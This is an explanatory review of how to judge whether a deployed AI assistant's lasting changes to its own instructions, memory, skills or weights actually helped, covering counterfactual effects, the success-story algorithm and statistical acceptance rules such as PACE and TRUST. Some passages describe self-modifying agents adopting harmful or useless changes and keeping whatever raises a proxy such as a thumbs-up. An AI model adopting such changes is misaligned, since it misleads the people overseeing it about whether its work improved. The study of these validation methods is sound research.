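# How to tell whether a deployed AI assistant's change to itself helped when there is no benchmark or answer key

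## What has to be measured, and why ordinary use gives no cheap answer

An AI assistant today is a language model plus the material around it: standing instructions, a memory of earlier sessions, tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and program logic that ties these together. Many assistants can edit some of this material. For example, a coding assistant that fails at a task may write a note about the failure, which the model will read when a similar task comes up. A self-modification is a lasting change that an assistant makes to whatever governs its later behaviour. Researchers have built self-modifying programs for decades, mostly for problems whose results are easy to score. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems as now moving from research prototypes into deployment, where they do real work for users.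 A person or an automatic rule then has to decide whether each change made the assistant better.

Only a lasting change counts as self-modification. Ren and colleagues separate an agent's configuration from its passing state, such as the conversation so far or a half-finished plan, which normally disappears when the task ends. An assistant that corrects its own mistake within one conversation has therefore not modified itself. The agent must also direct the change. In ordinary training, human engineers choose the data and schedule the updates, and *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) reserves the term self-evolution for systems in which the agent takes over that role.

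*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a small example. An agent fails three times at a coding problem, looks back over the attempts, notices that it keeps forgetting the case of an empty list, and stores a general rule: always check for empty inputs. On the next attempt it retrieves the rule and adds the check. An assistant could store the same lesson in several places:

- Memory: it records that the sales script crashed in March because that month's file had no rows.
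- Instruction: it adds "always check for empty inputs" to the text that the model reads at the start of every session.
- Skill: it writes a page on how to build data-import code, with the check as one step, and loads the page only when a task calls for it.
- Tool: it writes a small program that feeds an empty list to every new function and reports any crash.
- Weights: it trains the model on its own successful transcripts, which alters the model's numerical parameters, so that the model tends to add the check without a reminder.

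Ren and colleagues add control logic to the list. They treat skills as overlapping with the other kinds, since an assistant can store a skill as a document, a tool, a memory or a change of weights. Some kinds are also easier to undo than others. An engineer can delete a bad instruction in seconds, while a fault trained into the weights is hard even to locate.

The rule about empty inputs sounds sensible, but that is weak evidence that it helps. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) tested an agent on 100 simulated shopping requests, having it write itself a lesson after each failure. They stopped after four rounds because the agent showed no sign of improving. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that agents often wrote candidate changes that would have helped on new tasks, but the changes they adopted fell short of the best ones available.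 Recognising a good change seems to be harder than writing one.

### The effect of a change, on ten tasks

What anyone would like to know about the rule is its effect on outcomes, where an outcome is what happened in the world because of the assistant's work: the report was right, the bug stayed fixed. Score a good outcome as 1 and a bad one as 0. For each task x that the assistant meets in ordinary use, write Y(x, with) for the outcome when the rule is in place and Y(x, without) for the outcome when it is not. The world-level effect of the change is then

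average over all tasks x of [ Y(x, with) − Y(x, without) ].

The average covers the tasks this assistant receives, weighted by how often it receives them, so the same change can help one user's assistant and harm another's. Each task needs two outcomes, one with the change and one without, because the subtraction is done within a task.

Here are ten invented tasks for the assistant that wrote itself the rule.

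| Task | Without the rule | With the rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Average a list of orders that is sometimes empty | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 2. Merge two spreadsheets, one of them without rows | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 3. Write a nightly import that must halt if the file is empty | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4. Rename the columns of a table | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5. Fix a date that prints in the wrong format | 1 | 1 | 0 |
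| 6. Plot monthly sales | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7. Draft an email to a supplier | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8. Explain an error message | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9. Speed up a slow database query | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Repair a failing server configuration | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Successes | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | +1 |

The rule rescues two tasks, breaks one and leaves seven unchanged, for an effect of plus 10 points. The harm in task 3 is easy to overlook because the assistant handles the empty file, the import continues without an error, and nobody learns that the day's data never arrived. The average does not show this harm, since one rescue and no breakages would also give plus 10 points, as would five rescues and four breakages. A user might feel differently about the three cases.

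In real use the "without" column is missing, because on any given task the rule is either in the assistant's instructions or it is not. An observer sees seven successes in ten with the rule and has to guess how many there would have been without it. The rule's effect could be anywhere from minus 30 percentage points, if all ten tasks would have succeeded without it, to plus 70, if all ten would have failed. When each outcome is either a success or a failure, this range is always 100 points wide, whichever column is missing and however many tasks the observer has watched. It can be narrowed only by making an assumption or by running some tasks under the missing condition.

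A score that rises over time does not show that an agent's changes to itself helped, as Lin and colleagues point out. Their benchmark shows what a proper comparison requires when the experimenters control everything. An agent works through a series of simulated trading tasks and has five chances to update its memories or skills. At each stage, the experimenters freeze the stored material and run the agent on separate test tasks, alongside an agent that never updates. They also rerun the updated agent with its stored material switched off. With a method called SkillBoost, the updated agent scored 1.597 above the never-updating agent on tasks similar to the training ones, and 1.238 above itself with the skill switched off. With another method, SkillOpt, it scored 0.763 above the never-updating agent, but switching off its skill made almost no difference over the test tasks (−0.032), so it is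 doubtful how much of the gain came from the skill.

### Where the well-known methods got their answer

Researchers studying self-improvement have mostly avoided the problem by working where they have an oracle, meaning an easy and reliable way to check whether an attempt succeeded. They can then run a task as often as necessary, with and without a change, and compare the results. Where no automatic check was available, a person sometimes judged the results instead. Ren and colleagues recall EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving heuristics and whose success depended heavily on a user who read its output and removed the bad heuristics by hand.

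The methods from before 2025 are dated, but later systems still use their ways of checking whether an answer is right. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had a model write out its reasoning on thousands of questions with known answers, then retrained its weights only on the reasoning that led to the right answer. On a commonsense quiz, this brought a small model to 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a model 30 times its size.

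Reflexion, a method by Shinn and colleagues, stores written lessons without changing the model's weights. It identified failed attempts by comparing quiz answers with known answers, by using hand-written rules or a model's verdict in a simulated household, and by running unit tests (small programs that check a piece of code) on programming tasks. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) applies the design to home automation, where an evaluator also scores the run before the agent writes any lesson.

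*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays Minecraft and saves working programs as skills, such as one that crafts a stone shovel. The agent saves a program only after a critic, which is a second copy of the model, has read the game state and confirmed that the task is done. Its successor, *VoyagerVision* (2025), keeps the critic.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own program and is scored on two public coding benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses the same evaluation protocol, testing in stages because a full test of every new version would cost too much. On SWE-bench, a new agent first attempts 10 tasks, which exposes versions that cannot run or that solve no tasks, and only the best two agents from a later stage attempt the full set. On Polyglot, an agent must pass more than 40% of 10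 tasks before it attempts 50 unseen ones.

Test-time reinforcement learning, from 2025, trains a model without known answers. The model answers the same question many times, and training rewards the attempts that match the most common answer, which stands in for the correct one. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes a forerunner by Huang and colleagues, which used the consistency of a model's sampled answers to improve its reasoning without labelled data. Agreement measures consistency, not correctness, though it looks like the oracle best suited to ordinary use because nobody has to supply an answer. If the assistant writes twenty versions of a function and all of them fail to handle an empty list, the vote is unanimous but wrong. For an email to a supplier, there may be no majority, because no two drafts are the same.

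Even for products that learn from everyday work, the evidence of benefit tends to come from benchmarks. IBM's *ALTK Evolve* extracts rules from the records of an agent's completed tasks and keeps those that score well on frequency, impact and confidence. IBM reports a gain of 8.9 percentage points in completed scenarios, measured on AppWorld, a set of simulated tasks that involve calls to software services. The gain may well carry over to a customer's office, but the benchmark result can't establish that.

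### What these oracles presuppose

All the methods above let someone try a task again from the same starting point, which matters more than it seems to. In one run that Shinn and colleagues report, the agent has to examine a mug under a desk lamp and fails. It writes itself a lesson that includes going to desk 1, where the lamp stands. The experimenters reset the room, the agent goes to desk 1, and it succeeds. The lesson works very well in that room but is close to worthless in any other. In ordinary use, the assistant does not get the same starting point twice. By the second attempt, the files have changed, the email has gone out, and the user has learnt something from the first attempt and words the request differently. Some actions, such as the file deletions and financial transactions that Ren and colleagues mention, allow no second attempt at all.

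Someone also wrote the success test before the work began. Success is easiest to test in software, because compilers and unit tests return a plain pass or fail. When an assistant operates a whole computer, as Ren and colleagues note, success may depend on outside accounts or the user's particular circumstances, and a substantial share of what agents do has no formal success criterion. In Task 3, a test that only checks whether the import ran without an error would count the breakage as a success.

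The programming results of Shinn and colleagues, whose model wrote its own tests, show how much depends on the test. On one set of Python problems, HumanEval, only 1.4% of the solutions that passed those tests were wrong, and reflecting and revising raised the score from 80% to 91%. On another set, MBPP, 16.3% of the passing solutions were wrong, and the score fell from 80% to 77%. Shinn and colleagues also removed the tests on 50 hard problems in the language Rust. The agent still reflected and revised, and it solved 52%, against 60% for the same model without reflection and 68% with both tests and reflection. The difference between 52% and 60% is only four problems, so the size of the drop is uncertain. They suggest, plausibly, that without tests the agent could not tell when its code was already right and so kept editing it.

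Laboratory tests also give faster results. A unit test finishes in seconds, and the household agent in Reflexion counts an attempt as failed once it has taken more than 30 actions. In ordinary use, it may take weeks to learn whether a bug stayed fixed, and somebody might notice the missing data from task 3 when closing the quarterly accounts. By then the assistant has probably written a dozen more rules. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) lists interacting updates among the central constraints on the field, along with feedback quality and independent validation. Slow results make the interaction worse because more changes accumulate before the first result is in.

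A benchmark also has a fixed mix of tasks, but in ordinary use the mix shifts, for example when the user changes jobs or starts to trust the assistant with harder work. Lin and colleagues measured how much such shifts matter by testing each method on new tasks close to the training ones and on tasks that presented market information differently or brought in other opponents. On the close tasks, three of the five methods that evolve skills beat the agent that never updates, but on the altered tasks the same three fell below it. SkillOpt went from +0.763 on the close tasks to −0.273 on the altered ones. A judgment about whether a self-modification helped therefore applies to the mix of tasks it was based on, and may no longer hold when that mix changes.

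Finally, detecting a modest improvement takes many runs. Ten tasks can reveal that an agent fails to run, but they are too few to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one. Wang and colleagues compared their Minecraft agent with and without its skill library, at three runs each. The agent needed an average of 21 rounds to make an iron tool with the library and 29 without it, but the runs varied by 7 and 11 rounds respectively. For stone tools, the library made the agent slightly slower (11 rounds against 9). The advantage was clearer on unfamiliar tasks in a new world, where making a compass, for example, took 18 rounds with the library and 26 without. These comparisons required a simulator that restarts on command. In ordinary use, someone who asks for one report will not wait while the assistant produces thirty.

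### The three gaps

The first problem is that nobody sees what would have happened without the change. If the user with the rule about empty inputs has a better month after the rule than before it, the reason may be easier work, a newer model or another rule that the assistant added in the same week.

Even for the version of the assistant that actually ran, the outcome is usually missing, because users rarely report whether the work held up. The record instead contains proxies, which are easy to log and stand in for the outcome, such as a thumbs-up, a session that ended without complaint, or the assistant's own statement that the task went well. A second language model can grade the work, but it makes errors too. Experimenters who let a model revise its skills without any feedback can still learn whether the revisions helped, because they have a hidden answer key, which a deployed assistant's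 user lacks.

The last gap is too little data. Suppose every outcome were visible and the true success rates were 60% without the rule and 70% with it, as in the table. Each session supplies only one of the two columns. By the usual formula, the number of sessions needed on each side for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level is about

7.84 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 350.

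Judging one rule therefore takes 700 comparable sessions, and the rule in the table is unusually powerful, since it alters three tasks in ten. A rule that matters a tenth as often, with an effect of one point, needs about 37,000 sessions on each side of the comparison. Small samples cause trouble even in the laboratory. *MetaReflection* (2024) reports that testing learned instructions on a small set of held-out tasks makes its results noisy and its learning unstable. A single user's assistant may handle only a few dozen tasks a week, few of them alike, and rewrite its own rules several times in that period.

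## Theory: rules for keeping or undoing a change

An assistant in ordinary use cannot repeat last week without its latest change. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) presents the success-story algorithm, a rule for which changes a learner in this position should keep. The learner runs only once and can never go back to an earlier time. It occasionally receives rewards from its surroundings, and it can change its own policy, meaning whatever determines its choice of actions.

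### Keeping a change while reward speeds up

Before the learner makes a change, it saves a copy of whatever it is about to overwrite. It keeps these copies on a stack, newest on top, each with the time and the total reward so far. Every so often, the algorithm calculates the average reward per unit of time since the newest surviving change. It compares this rate with the rate since the surviving change before it or, if there is no earlier change, the rate over the learner's whole life. If the rate since the newest change is not higher, the algorithm restores the saved copy and repeats the test on the next change down the stack. It stops at the first change that passes.

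Write R(t) for the total reward at time t, and t₁, t₂ and so on for the times of the surviving changes, oldest first. After the algorithm has run,

R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(t₁)]/(t − t₁) < [R(t) − R(t₂)]/(t − t₂) < …

For example, suppose an assistant has worked for 100 hours and collected a total reward of 60. It made change A at hour 40, when its total reward was 20, and change B at hour 80, when its total reward was 50.

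| Counting from | Reward since then | Hours since then | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start of its life | 60 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Change A | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |
| Change B | 10 | 20 | 0.50 |

The algorithm undoes B because the rate since B is lower than the rate since A. It keeps A because the rate since A is higher than the rate over the whole life.

The test compares the assistant's rate of earning before and after a change. The assistant earned 0.50 an hour before A, 0.75 between A and B, and 0.50 after B. The rate from A onwards is an average over the last two stretches, so the rate after B can exceed it only by exceeding 0.75. The comparison for A includes everything earned later, so A gets credit for any later improvements it made possible. For example, a habit of writing clearer notes might earn nothing itself but still improve every lesson the assistant writes afterwards.

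The reward rate since A also depends on the changes made after it. If B had brought in no reward for 20 hours, the total would be 50, and the rate would be 0.50 both since A and over the whole life. The algorithm would then undo A as well, although nothing was wrong with A.

Schmidhuber and colleagues tested the success-story algorithm in a simulated maze of 23 by 23 squares with up to seven goals. The learner searched for short programs to steer it to each goal. Whenever a program worked, the learner became more likely to try its instructions again, which could slow the search for the next goal. It had to find four goals, ten times over, then five, six and seven. When it carried its policy over from each set of goals to the next, it needed 1,820,000 steps in all without the algorithm and 873,000 with it. At the end, 996 changes to parts of the policy were in force without the algorithm and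 63 with it.

Some of the gain came from undoing changes that had once looked good. After finding the fifth goal, the learner favoured that solution so strongly that it was slow to find the sixth, and the algorithm removed enough of this bias to speed up the search. The algorithm also made the size of the learner's changes matter less. Schmidhuber and colleagues tried 95 settings, and the learner found every goal in acceptable time at all of them with the algorithm, while only small changes worked without it. However, mistakes in the maze had less lasting effect than a single life suggests, because the learner returned to the starting square before each trial program.

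### What the rule takes for granted

The algorithm needs a reward from its environment. In the maze, the simulator calculated that reward and gave the learner more for a shorter path. An assistant in ordinary use usually has only a proxy, such as a thumbs-up, and the algorithm will keep whichever changes raise that proxy.

The comparison also assumes that the work did not become easier or harder at the same time as a change. Suppose the tasks after hour 80 were harder and would have brought in only 0.40 an hour without B. Then B raised the rate by 0.10, but the algorithm still undid it. Similarly, easier tasks after hour 40 could explain all of A's apparent success. A related problem arises if an assistant tends to rewrite itself after an unusually bad week, because the next week is likely to be better anyway.

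Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that at each test, the algorithm has only one experience to judge a change by, the reward per unit of time since the change was made. Changes that pass are tested again later, so one that passed by luck may still be undone, but the algorithm does not automatically retry a good change that it has undone. The researchers also say that the method makes little sense where reward keeps falling whatever the learner does, because then no change can pass. An assistant whose user trusts it with harder work each month could be in this situation even if every change it makes helps.

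### From proof to statistical evidence

Schmidhuber later proposed a much stricter rule. His Gödel machine (2003) rewrites itself only after finding a formal proof that the rewrite is more useful than continuing as before, which includes continuing to search for proofs. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that uncertainty about the world does not rule this out, because the proof can be about probabilities. But it is hard to find the proof, and to get a model of the world accurate enough to base it on. For the rule about empty inputs, a proof would need a formal account of which files the user will send and what she wants done with the empty ones.

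Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test on scored tasks. The simplest rule, greedy acceptance, adopts a change if the changed version scores higher than the current one on a set of tasks. A statistical test is necessary because, with few tasks, chance often decides which version scores higher. *Masked Erosion* (2026) gives the probability that a greedy rule accepts a change with no effect as (1 − p)/2, where p is the probability of a tie. If one comparison in ten ends in a tie, the rule accepts 45% of such changes. An assistant that proposes twenty of them, each tested on fresh tasks, will adopt about nine.

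A conventional significance test at the 5% level would accept far fewer, but the errors still accumulate over a long run. With twenty useless changes and independent tests, the chance of accepting at least one is 64%. Wu and colleagues therefore limit the chance of accepting any useless change over the whole run. If that limit is 5%, the kth change tested can have an error probability of 0.05/[k(k + 1)], which is 2.5% for the first change, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. These probabilities never add up to more than 5%, however many changes the assistant tests. The tester must also freeze each changed version before collecting the evidence used to judge it.

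The shrinking allowance makes later improvements hard to accept. Wu and colleagues calculated acceptance rates for simulated changes with an average effect of 0.10 on a scale from −1 to +1, using at most 512 observations. The test accepts such a change 28.7% of the time at the 5% level but only 4.6% of the time at the stricter level used for the tenth change.

They also ran 2,000 simulated sequences in which a program adjusted its own settings for numerical integration over 40 rounds. A rule that adopted any change that looked better on eight trial tasks accepted at least one that was not an improvement in 76.5% of the sequences. The rule with the 5% limit never did, and it ended with a slightly higher success rate (77.7% against 75.8%), but it used 8.9 times as many comparisons. A separate 5% test for each change, without an overall limit, also made no errors and needed less testing. On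 a version of the task with stricter accuracy requirements, all three rules finished at the same success rate, so the extra testing didn't help.

In their trial with a real learning system, an image classifier, each decision used 25,000 paired comparisons. The first change raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points and passed. The second had appeared to raise accuracy by 0.4 points during development, but the gain disappeared on the images used for confirmation, and the rule rejected it. These two decisions show that the procedure can be carried out on a learning system, but two are too few to estimate how often it errs.

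### Evidence as a running bet

A tester who checks the results after every batch of tasks and stops at the first result that passes the 5% threshold gives a useless change several chances to pass by luck. With five evenly spaced checks, a useless change passes about 14% of the time. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) avoids this problem with an e-value, a measure of evidence that works like a gambler's winnings.

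The tester runs both versions on each task and ignores the task if both succeed or both fail. A task counts as a win if only the changed version succeeds and as a loss if only the current version does. The tester starts with an imaginary sum of 1 and bets half of the current sum on a win each time, so a win multiplies the sum by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the change is useless, wins and losses are equally likely, and the bet is fair. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning 1 into 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. PACE accepts the change when the sum reaches 20, so the chance of accepting a useless change is at most 5%, even if the tester checks the sum after every task and chooses when to stop.

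Eight wins in a row are enough to reach 20, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6, but a modest improvement takes many more tasks to prove. The rule about empty inputs fixed two tasks in ten and broke one. At the same rates, a pool of 40 tasks, the size ZayxShawn used, would produce eight wins and four losses, leaving the sum at about 1.6. To reach 20, the tester would need about 80 tasks on which the two versions differ. Since they differ on three tasks in ten, the tester would have to run both versions on between 250 and 300 tasks.

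ZayxShawn tested small Qwen2.5 models, mainly on school mathematics problems, using 40 problems to decide whether to keep each change and 120 others to check those decisions. In one experiment, the model started with a harmful instruction, so removing it was a large improvement. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, greedy acceptance adopted 3.4 changes per run, 42% of which were not improvements. PACE adopted one change per run, the removal of the harmful instruction. Both rules raised accuracy by 57 percentage points.

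In another experiment, there was no large improvement to find, and the model's answers varied at random. The assistant adopted between 13 and 21 changes per run under greedy acceptance, depending on the model, and fewer than one under PACE. Greedy acceptance lowered the smallest model's score by 4.9 points but did not lower the largest model's. These figures are averages over three to five runs. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did about as well as PACE in both experiments, so most of the benefit seems to come from requiring real evidence before adopting a change. PACE's 5% limit applies to each change separately, so an assistant that tests 100 useless changes could still adopt five of them.

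### TRUST, step by step

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proposes a rule called TRUST, which limits the proportion of bad changes among those the assistant accepts. This is less strict than avoiding even one bad change in the whole run, so the assistant can accept more good ones.

Each round begins with a proposed change. The tester draws tasks at random from a fixed pool, runs both versions on each, and subtracts the current version's score from the changed version's to get the difference D. Scores range from 0 to 1, with partial credit allowed, so D lies between −1 and +1.

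The tester then bets against the hypothesis that the change is harmful, where harmful means that it lowers the average score by at least a set margin. Gao and colleagues used a margin of 0.10. They convert each difference to Y = (1 + D)/2, which turns a complete loss into 0, a tie into 0.5 and a complete win into 1. A change that costs exactly 0.10 has an average Y of 0.45. On a task that no earlier round has used, the result multiplies the running sum by

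1 + η × (Y − 0.45)/0.45,

where η is the fraction that the tester stakes. If η is 0.5, a win multiplies the sum by 1.61, a tie by 1.06 and a loss by 0.5.

Ties increase the sum because they are evidence against a loss of 10 points. With enough ties, a change can pass even if it has no effect or loses a few points. Gao and colleagues tolerate this because it makes real improvements easier to accept.

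The tasks go back into the pool after each round, so later changes may suit them particularly well. TRUST corrects for this by raising the break-even value of 0.45 according to how likely an earlier round is to have used the task. In the main experiments, the increase was at most 0.01.

The sum that a change has to reach depends on an error budget. Gao and colleagues set the budget at 0.30 for 30 rounds, which by default allows 0.01 per round. For the first change, the sum must reach 1/0.01, or 100. The requirement falls to 50 after the assistant has accepted one change and to 20 after it has accepted four, unless a preset cap stops the fall earlier. TRUST can lower the requirement because one bad change among five accepted changes is a smaller proportion than one bad change on its own. Before each test begins, a language model reads the proposed change and the earlier results, and can adjust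 that round's share of the budget. A poor allocation wastes budget but does not break the guarantee, because TRUST never uses more than the total.

The guarantee concerns the false evolution rate, defined as the expected value of

(harmful changes accepted) / (all changes accepted),

which counts as zero if the assistant accepts nothing. Gao and colleagues prove that this rate stays at or below the budget, provided that the correction for reused tasks is large enough. With their settings, this means that on average no more than 30% of the accepted changes lower the score by 10 points or more. That is a weak promise, and TRUST did considerably better in the experiments.

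They tested it with two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, on three benchmarks. HotpotQA questions require facts from several articles, DROP combines reading with counting and arithmetic, and APPS is a set of programming problems. Each of the six combinations of model and benchmark had five runs of 30 rounds. For these results, they counted every accepted change that was not an improvement as inferior, which is stricter than the count in the guarantee. The figures below are averages over the six combinations.

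| Acceptance rule | Accepted changes that were inferior | Final gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.59% | 23.6 |
| PACE | 1.11% | 22.4 |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 24.8 |

Greedy acceptance clearly let through many more inferior changes. The standard errors imply that TRUST's 2.78% comes from only two of its 30 runs, so the small difference from PACE means little. The final gains are also close, and greedy acceptance finished ahead of TRUST in two of the six combinations. TRUST's clearer advantage over greedy acceptance is stability. The largest drop in score during a run averaged 0.05 points under TRUST and 5.0 points under greedy acceptance.

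TRUST also accepted only 11% to 21% of the available improvements in each combination. It presumably did well because the few it accepted were large. Gao and colleagues also tested two versions of Wu and colleagues' rule, which limits errors over a whole run. One version never accepted a change, and the other accepted three across all its runs.

### Better decisions, similar results

Avoiding bad changes does not always lead to a better assistant. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) followed a plan written before the runs and had small Qwen2.5 models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' queries and solving school mathematics problems. With 16 scored tasks, a rule calibrated on earlier data ended 2.1 points behind greedy acceptance, and a rule that chose a change on half of the tasks and confirmed it on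 the other half ended 1.6 points behind. Both differences could be due to chance. A conventional significance test did much worse on question sorting, where it fell 7.4 points behind with one model and 12.3 with another because it rejected so many useful changes. This part of the study did not test TRUST or PACE.

Hu and Tang suggest a reason why greedy acceptance held up. A version accepted partly by luck has an inflated score on the tasks used to select it. If the assistant reuses those tasks, the next change has to beat the inflated score, which may make the greedy rule stricter than it looks. Hu and Tang did not isolate this effect.

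Reusing tasks also weakens the mathematical guarantees. Hu and Tang point out that PACE's 5% guarantee holds for one fixed change on fresh tasks, but not if the tester first picks the best of several candidates or returns to the same tasks round after round. TRUST corrects for reuse, but Gao and colleagues have no way to calculate the right size of the correction from data. The size affected the results with DeepSeek on HotpotQA, where the share of inferior changes was 23.33% without a correction and zero with a maximum correction of 0.03.

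Under any acceptance rule, the score that led to a change's adoption is a poor estimate of how much the change helped. Hu and Tang started the newer Qwen3.5-4B from an instruction that already worked well, which is closer to the position of a deployed assistant. After 20 rounds with 16 scored tasks, the model appeared to have gained 12.5 points on question sorting and 14.1 on bank queries. On 600 separate tasks, its accuracy had fallen by 2.2 points on question sorting and had not changed on bank queries. Across their experiments with 16 tasks, checking the first and latest versions on 64 tasks not used for selection removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the estimated gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many real improvements.

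### Repairing failures without breaking successes

An assistant often changes itself in response to a failure, and the change may then damage work that it used to do well, as the rule about empty inputs did with the nightly import. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, base their acceptance rule on this risk. Let Z be the share of tasks on which the current version fails, and let L be the improvement on those tasks, counted as a share of all tasks. Let D be the average size of the change, up or down, on the tasks that the current version does successfully. Then

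overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D.

In the earlier example, the assistant failed at four tasks in ten without the rule about empty inputs, and adding the rule fixed two of them, so Z is 0.4 and L is 0.2. One of its six successes became a failure, so D is 1/6. The formula gives 0.2 − 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1, which matches the ten-point gain in the table. Cai and colleagues set a minimum for L and a maximum for D, allow for measurement error, and accept a change only if the guaranteed gain is still positive.

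Because of this caution, the rule stops accepting changes once the success rate is high enough. Suppose that every task either succeeds or fails and that the maximum for D is 0.10. Once the assistant succeeds at 91% of its tasks, repairing all the remaining failures could add only 9 points, while the rule has to allow for a possible loss of 9.1 points on the successes, so it cannot accept any further change, even one that breaks nothing. Cai and colleagues offer a second rule that subtracts measured losses instead and can keep accepting changes past that point. However, smaller gains take more testing to confirm. When failed tasks earn partial credit, the average score can approach its maximum while the failure rate stays fixed. Cai and colleagues prove that the expected number of test runs must then, in the worst case, grow at least in proportion to one over the gap between the score and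 its maximum.

An experiment on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, illustrates the theory with an agent that makes lasting changes to the Python program around a fixed language model. It compares three ways of producing changes: generating them independently, revising them without labels, and revising them with feedback about outcomes. Each method produced 96 candidates, divided among four settings. In each setting, 48 scored tasks determined which candidates to accept, whether or not the method itself had used feedback. Another 56 tasks served as a check, with three fresh runs of both versions on each. The target was an L of at least 0.05 and a D of no more than 0.50.

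| How the agent produced changes | Met the target on the check tasks | 90% interval | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 38.5% | 13.5% to 64.6% | 2 of 96 |
| Revision without labels | 26.0% | 3.1% to 47.9% | 0 of 96 |
| Revision with outcome feedback | 34.4% | 12.5% to 56.3% | 0 of 96 |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the three methods or to show whether outcome feedback helps. Meeting the target also does not guarantee an improvement. With D as high as 0.50, an L of 0.05 guarantees an overall gain only if the current version fails at more than 90% of its tasks.

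The experiment shows how hard it is to recognise a good change. The acceptance rule approved only two of 288 candidates. Cai and colleagues later re-examined three promising candidates and found good evidence that one of them, a revision with outcome feedback, raised the success rate on the check tasks by at least 5.6 percentage points. On the original 48 tasks, its estimated L was 0.146, well above the target, but the rule rejected it because, with so few tasks, the true value could have been as low as 0.038.

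### The missing pool of tasks

All of these statistical rules require a pool of scored tasks that both the old and the new version can run. ZayxShawn had 40 mathematics problems with known answers, and Gao and colleagues had 200 validation examples for each benchmark. In ordinary use, an assistant rarely gets scores for its work or runs the same job twice.

ZayxShawn points out that PACE can use preferences between two results instead of scores from an answer key, so a user could look at two drafts of an email and choose the better one. Both versions would still have to run, and the user would have to make about 80 clear choices to confirm a single rule that helps as much as the one about empty inputs. Wu and colleagues also stress that a statistical guarantee covers only the objective and the mix of tasks in the test.

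The success-story algorithm doesn't need a pool because it never reruns the old version on the same task. However, it relies on a reward from its environment, and it evaluates each surviving change by all the reward received since that change, even though other things may have affected that reward.

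## Controlled experiments: changes made without feedback, then tested against a hidden answer key

Researchers can study how well a model improves itself without an answer key by hiding the key from it. The model changes its own skills or instructions without seeing any results, and the experimenters then run the old and new versions on tasks with known answers. Like many deployed assistants, the model has only its own sense of what counts as an improvement when it makes the change. If that sense is reliable, the new version should score higher than the old one.

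### Thirty rewrites of an expert's skill

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, gave six language models skills written by human experts. In each of thirty rounds, a model received the current text of a skill, one sentence about the skill's topic, and an instruction to identify problems and improve the skill. It received no tasks, runs or verdict on its work. Each rewrite replaced the previous one. The model that rewrote a skill also used it in the tests, so it could adapt the skill to its own way of working.

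The main benchmark, from *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), has 87 tasks in fields such as finance, office work and software engineering. An agent works through each task in many steps, and a program checks the final result. The other two benchmarks are 760 logic questions from LogicBench and 1,100 medical calculations from MedCalc-Bench, which a model answers in one go with the skill in its prompt. The table gives the average share of tasks or questions that the six models got right.

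| Benchmark | Expert's skill | After 1 rewrite | After 30 rewrites | No skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 40.2% | 33.1% | 25.7% | – |
| LogicBench | 86.2% | 81.0% | 71.4% | about 71% |
| MedCalc-Bench | 89.7% | 84.8% | 78.7% | 81.1% |

By the thirtieth round of rewriting, every model did worse on every benchmark than it had with the expert-written skills. Those skills had added about 15 points on LogicBench and 9 on MedCalc-Bench, and the rewriting wiped out both gains. On SkillsBench, the average loss was 7.1 points after one rewrite, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after thirty. MiMo-V2.5-Pro was the only model to improve on any benchmark after its first rewrite. It gained 2.3 points on SkillsBench, or two tasks out of 87, but by round thirty it had lost 11.5 points.

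The main SkillsBench figures come from a single run of each task, so chance affects them. GPT-5.6-Luna lost 23.0 points in that run but only 13.2 on average when Guo and colleagues ran the whole benchmark sixteen times. Using 13.2 instead would lower the average loss for the six models from 14.6 points to about 13. The rewritten skills scored lower in all sixteen runs, so there is no doubt that they did worse. The model solved fourteen tasks at least once with the expert's skill but never with the rewritten one, and only two tasks showed the reverse.

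Even a simple rule that compared scores before accepting a change would have stopped most of these losses at the first rewrite, but it needs test results that this design hides from the model.

### What the model would have written anyway

A model that rewrites a skill without feedback can draw only on the existing text and on what it already tends to write about the topic, which Guo and colleagues call the model's prior. To measure this prior, they asked each model to write ten skills from the one-sentence topic, without seeing the expert's skill. They split the expert's skill into items, such as list entries, paragraphs and blocks of code, and counted how many of the model's ten skills contained each item.

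Suppose an expert has written a skill for importing sales data. All ten drafts would probably include the expert's instruction to check that the file opens, but none would mention that the Lyon office leaves out the header row, because only someone who has worked with those files could know that.

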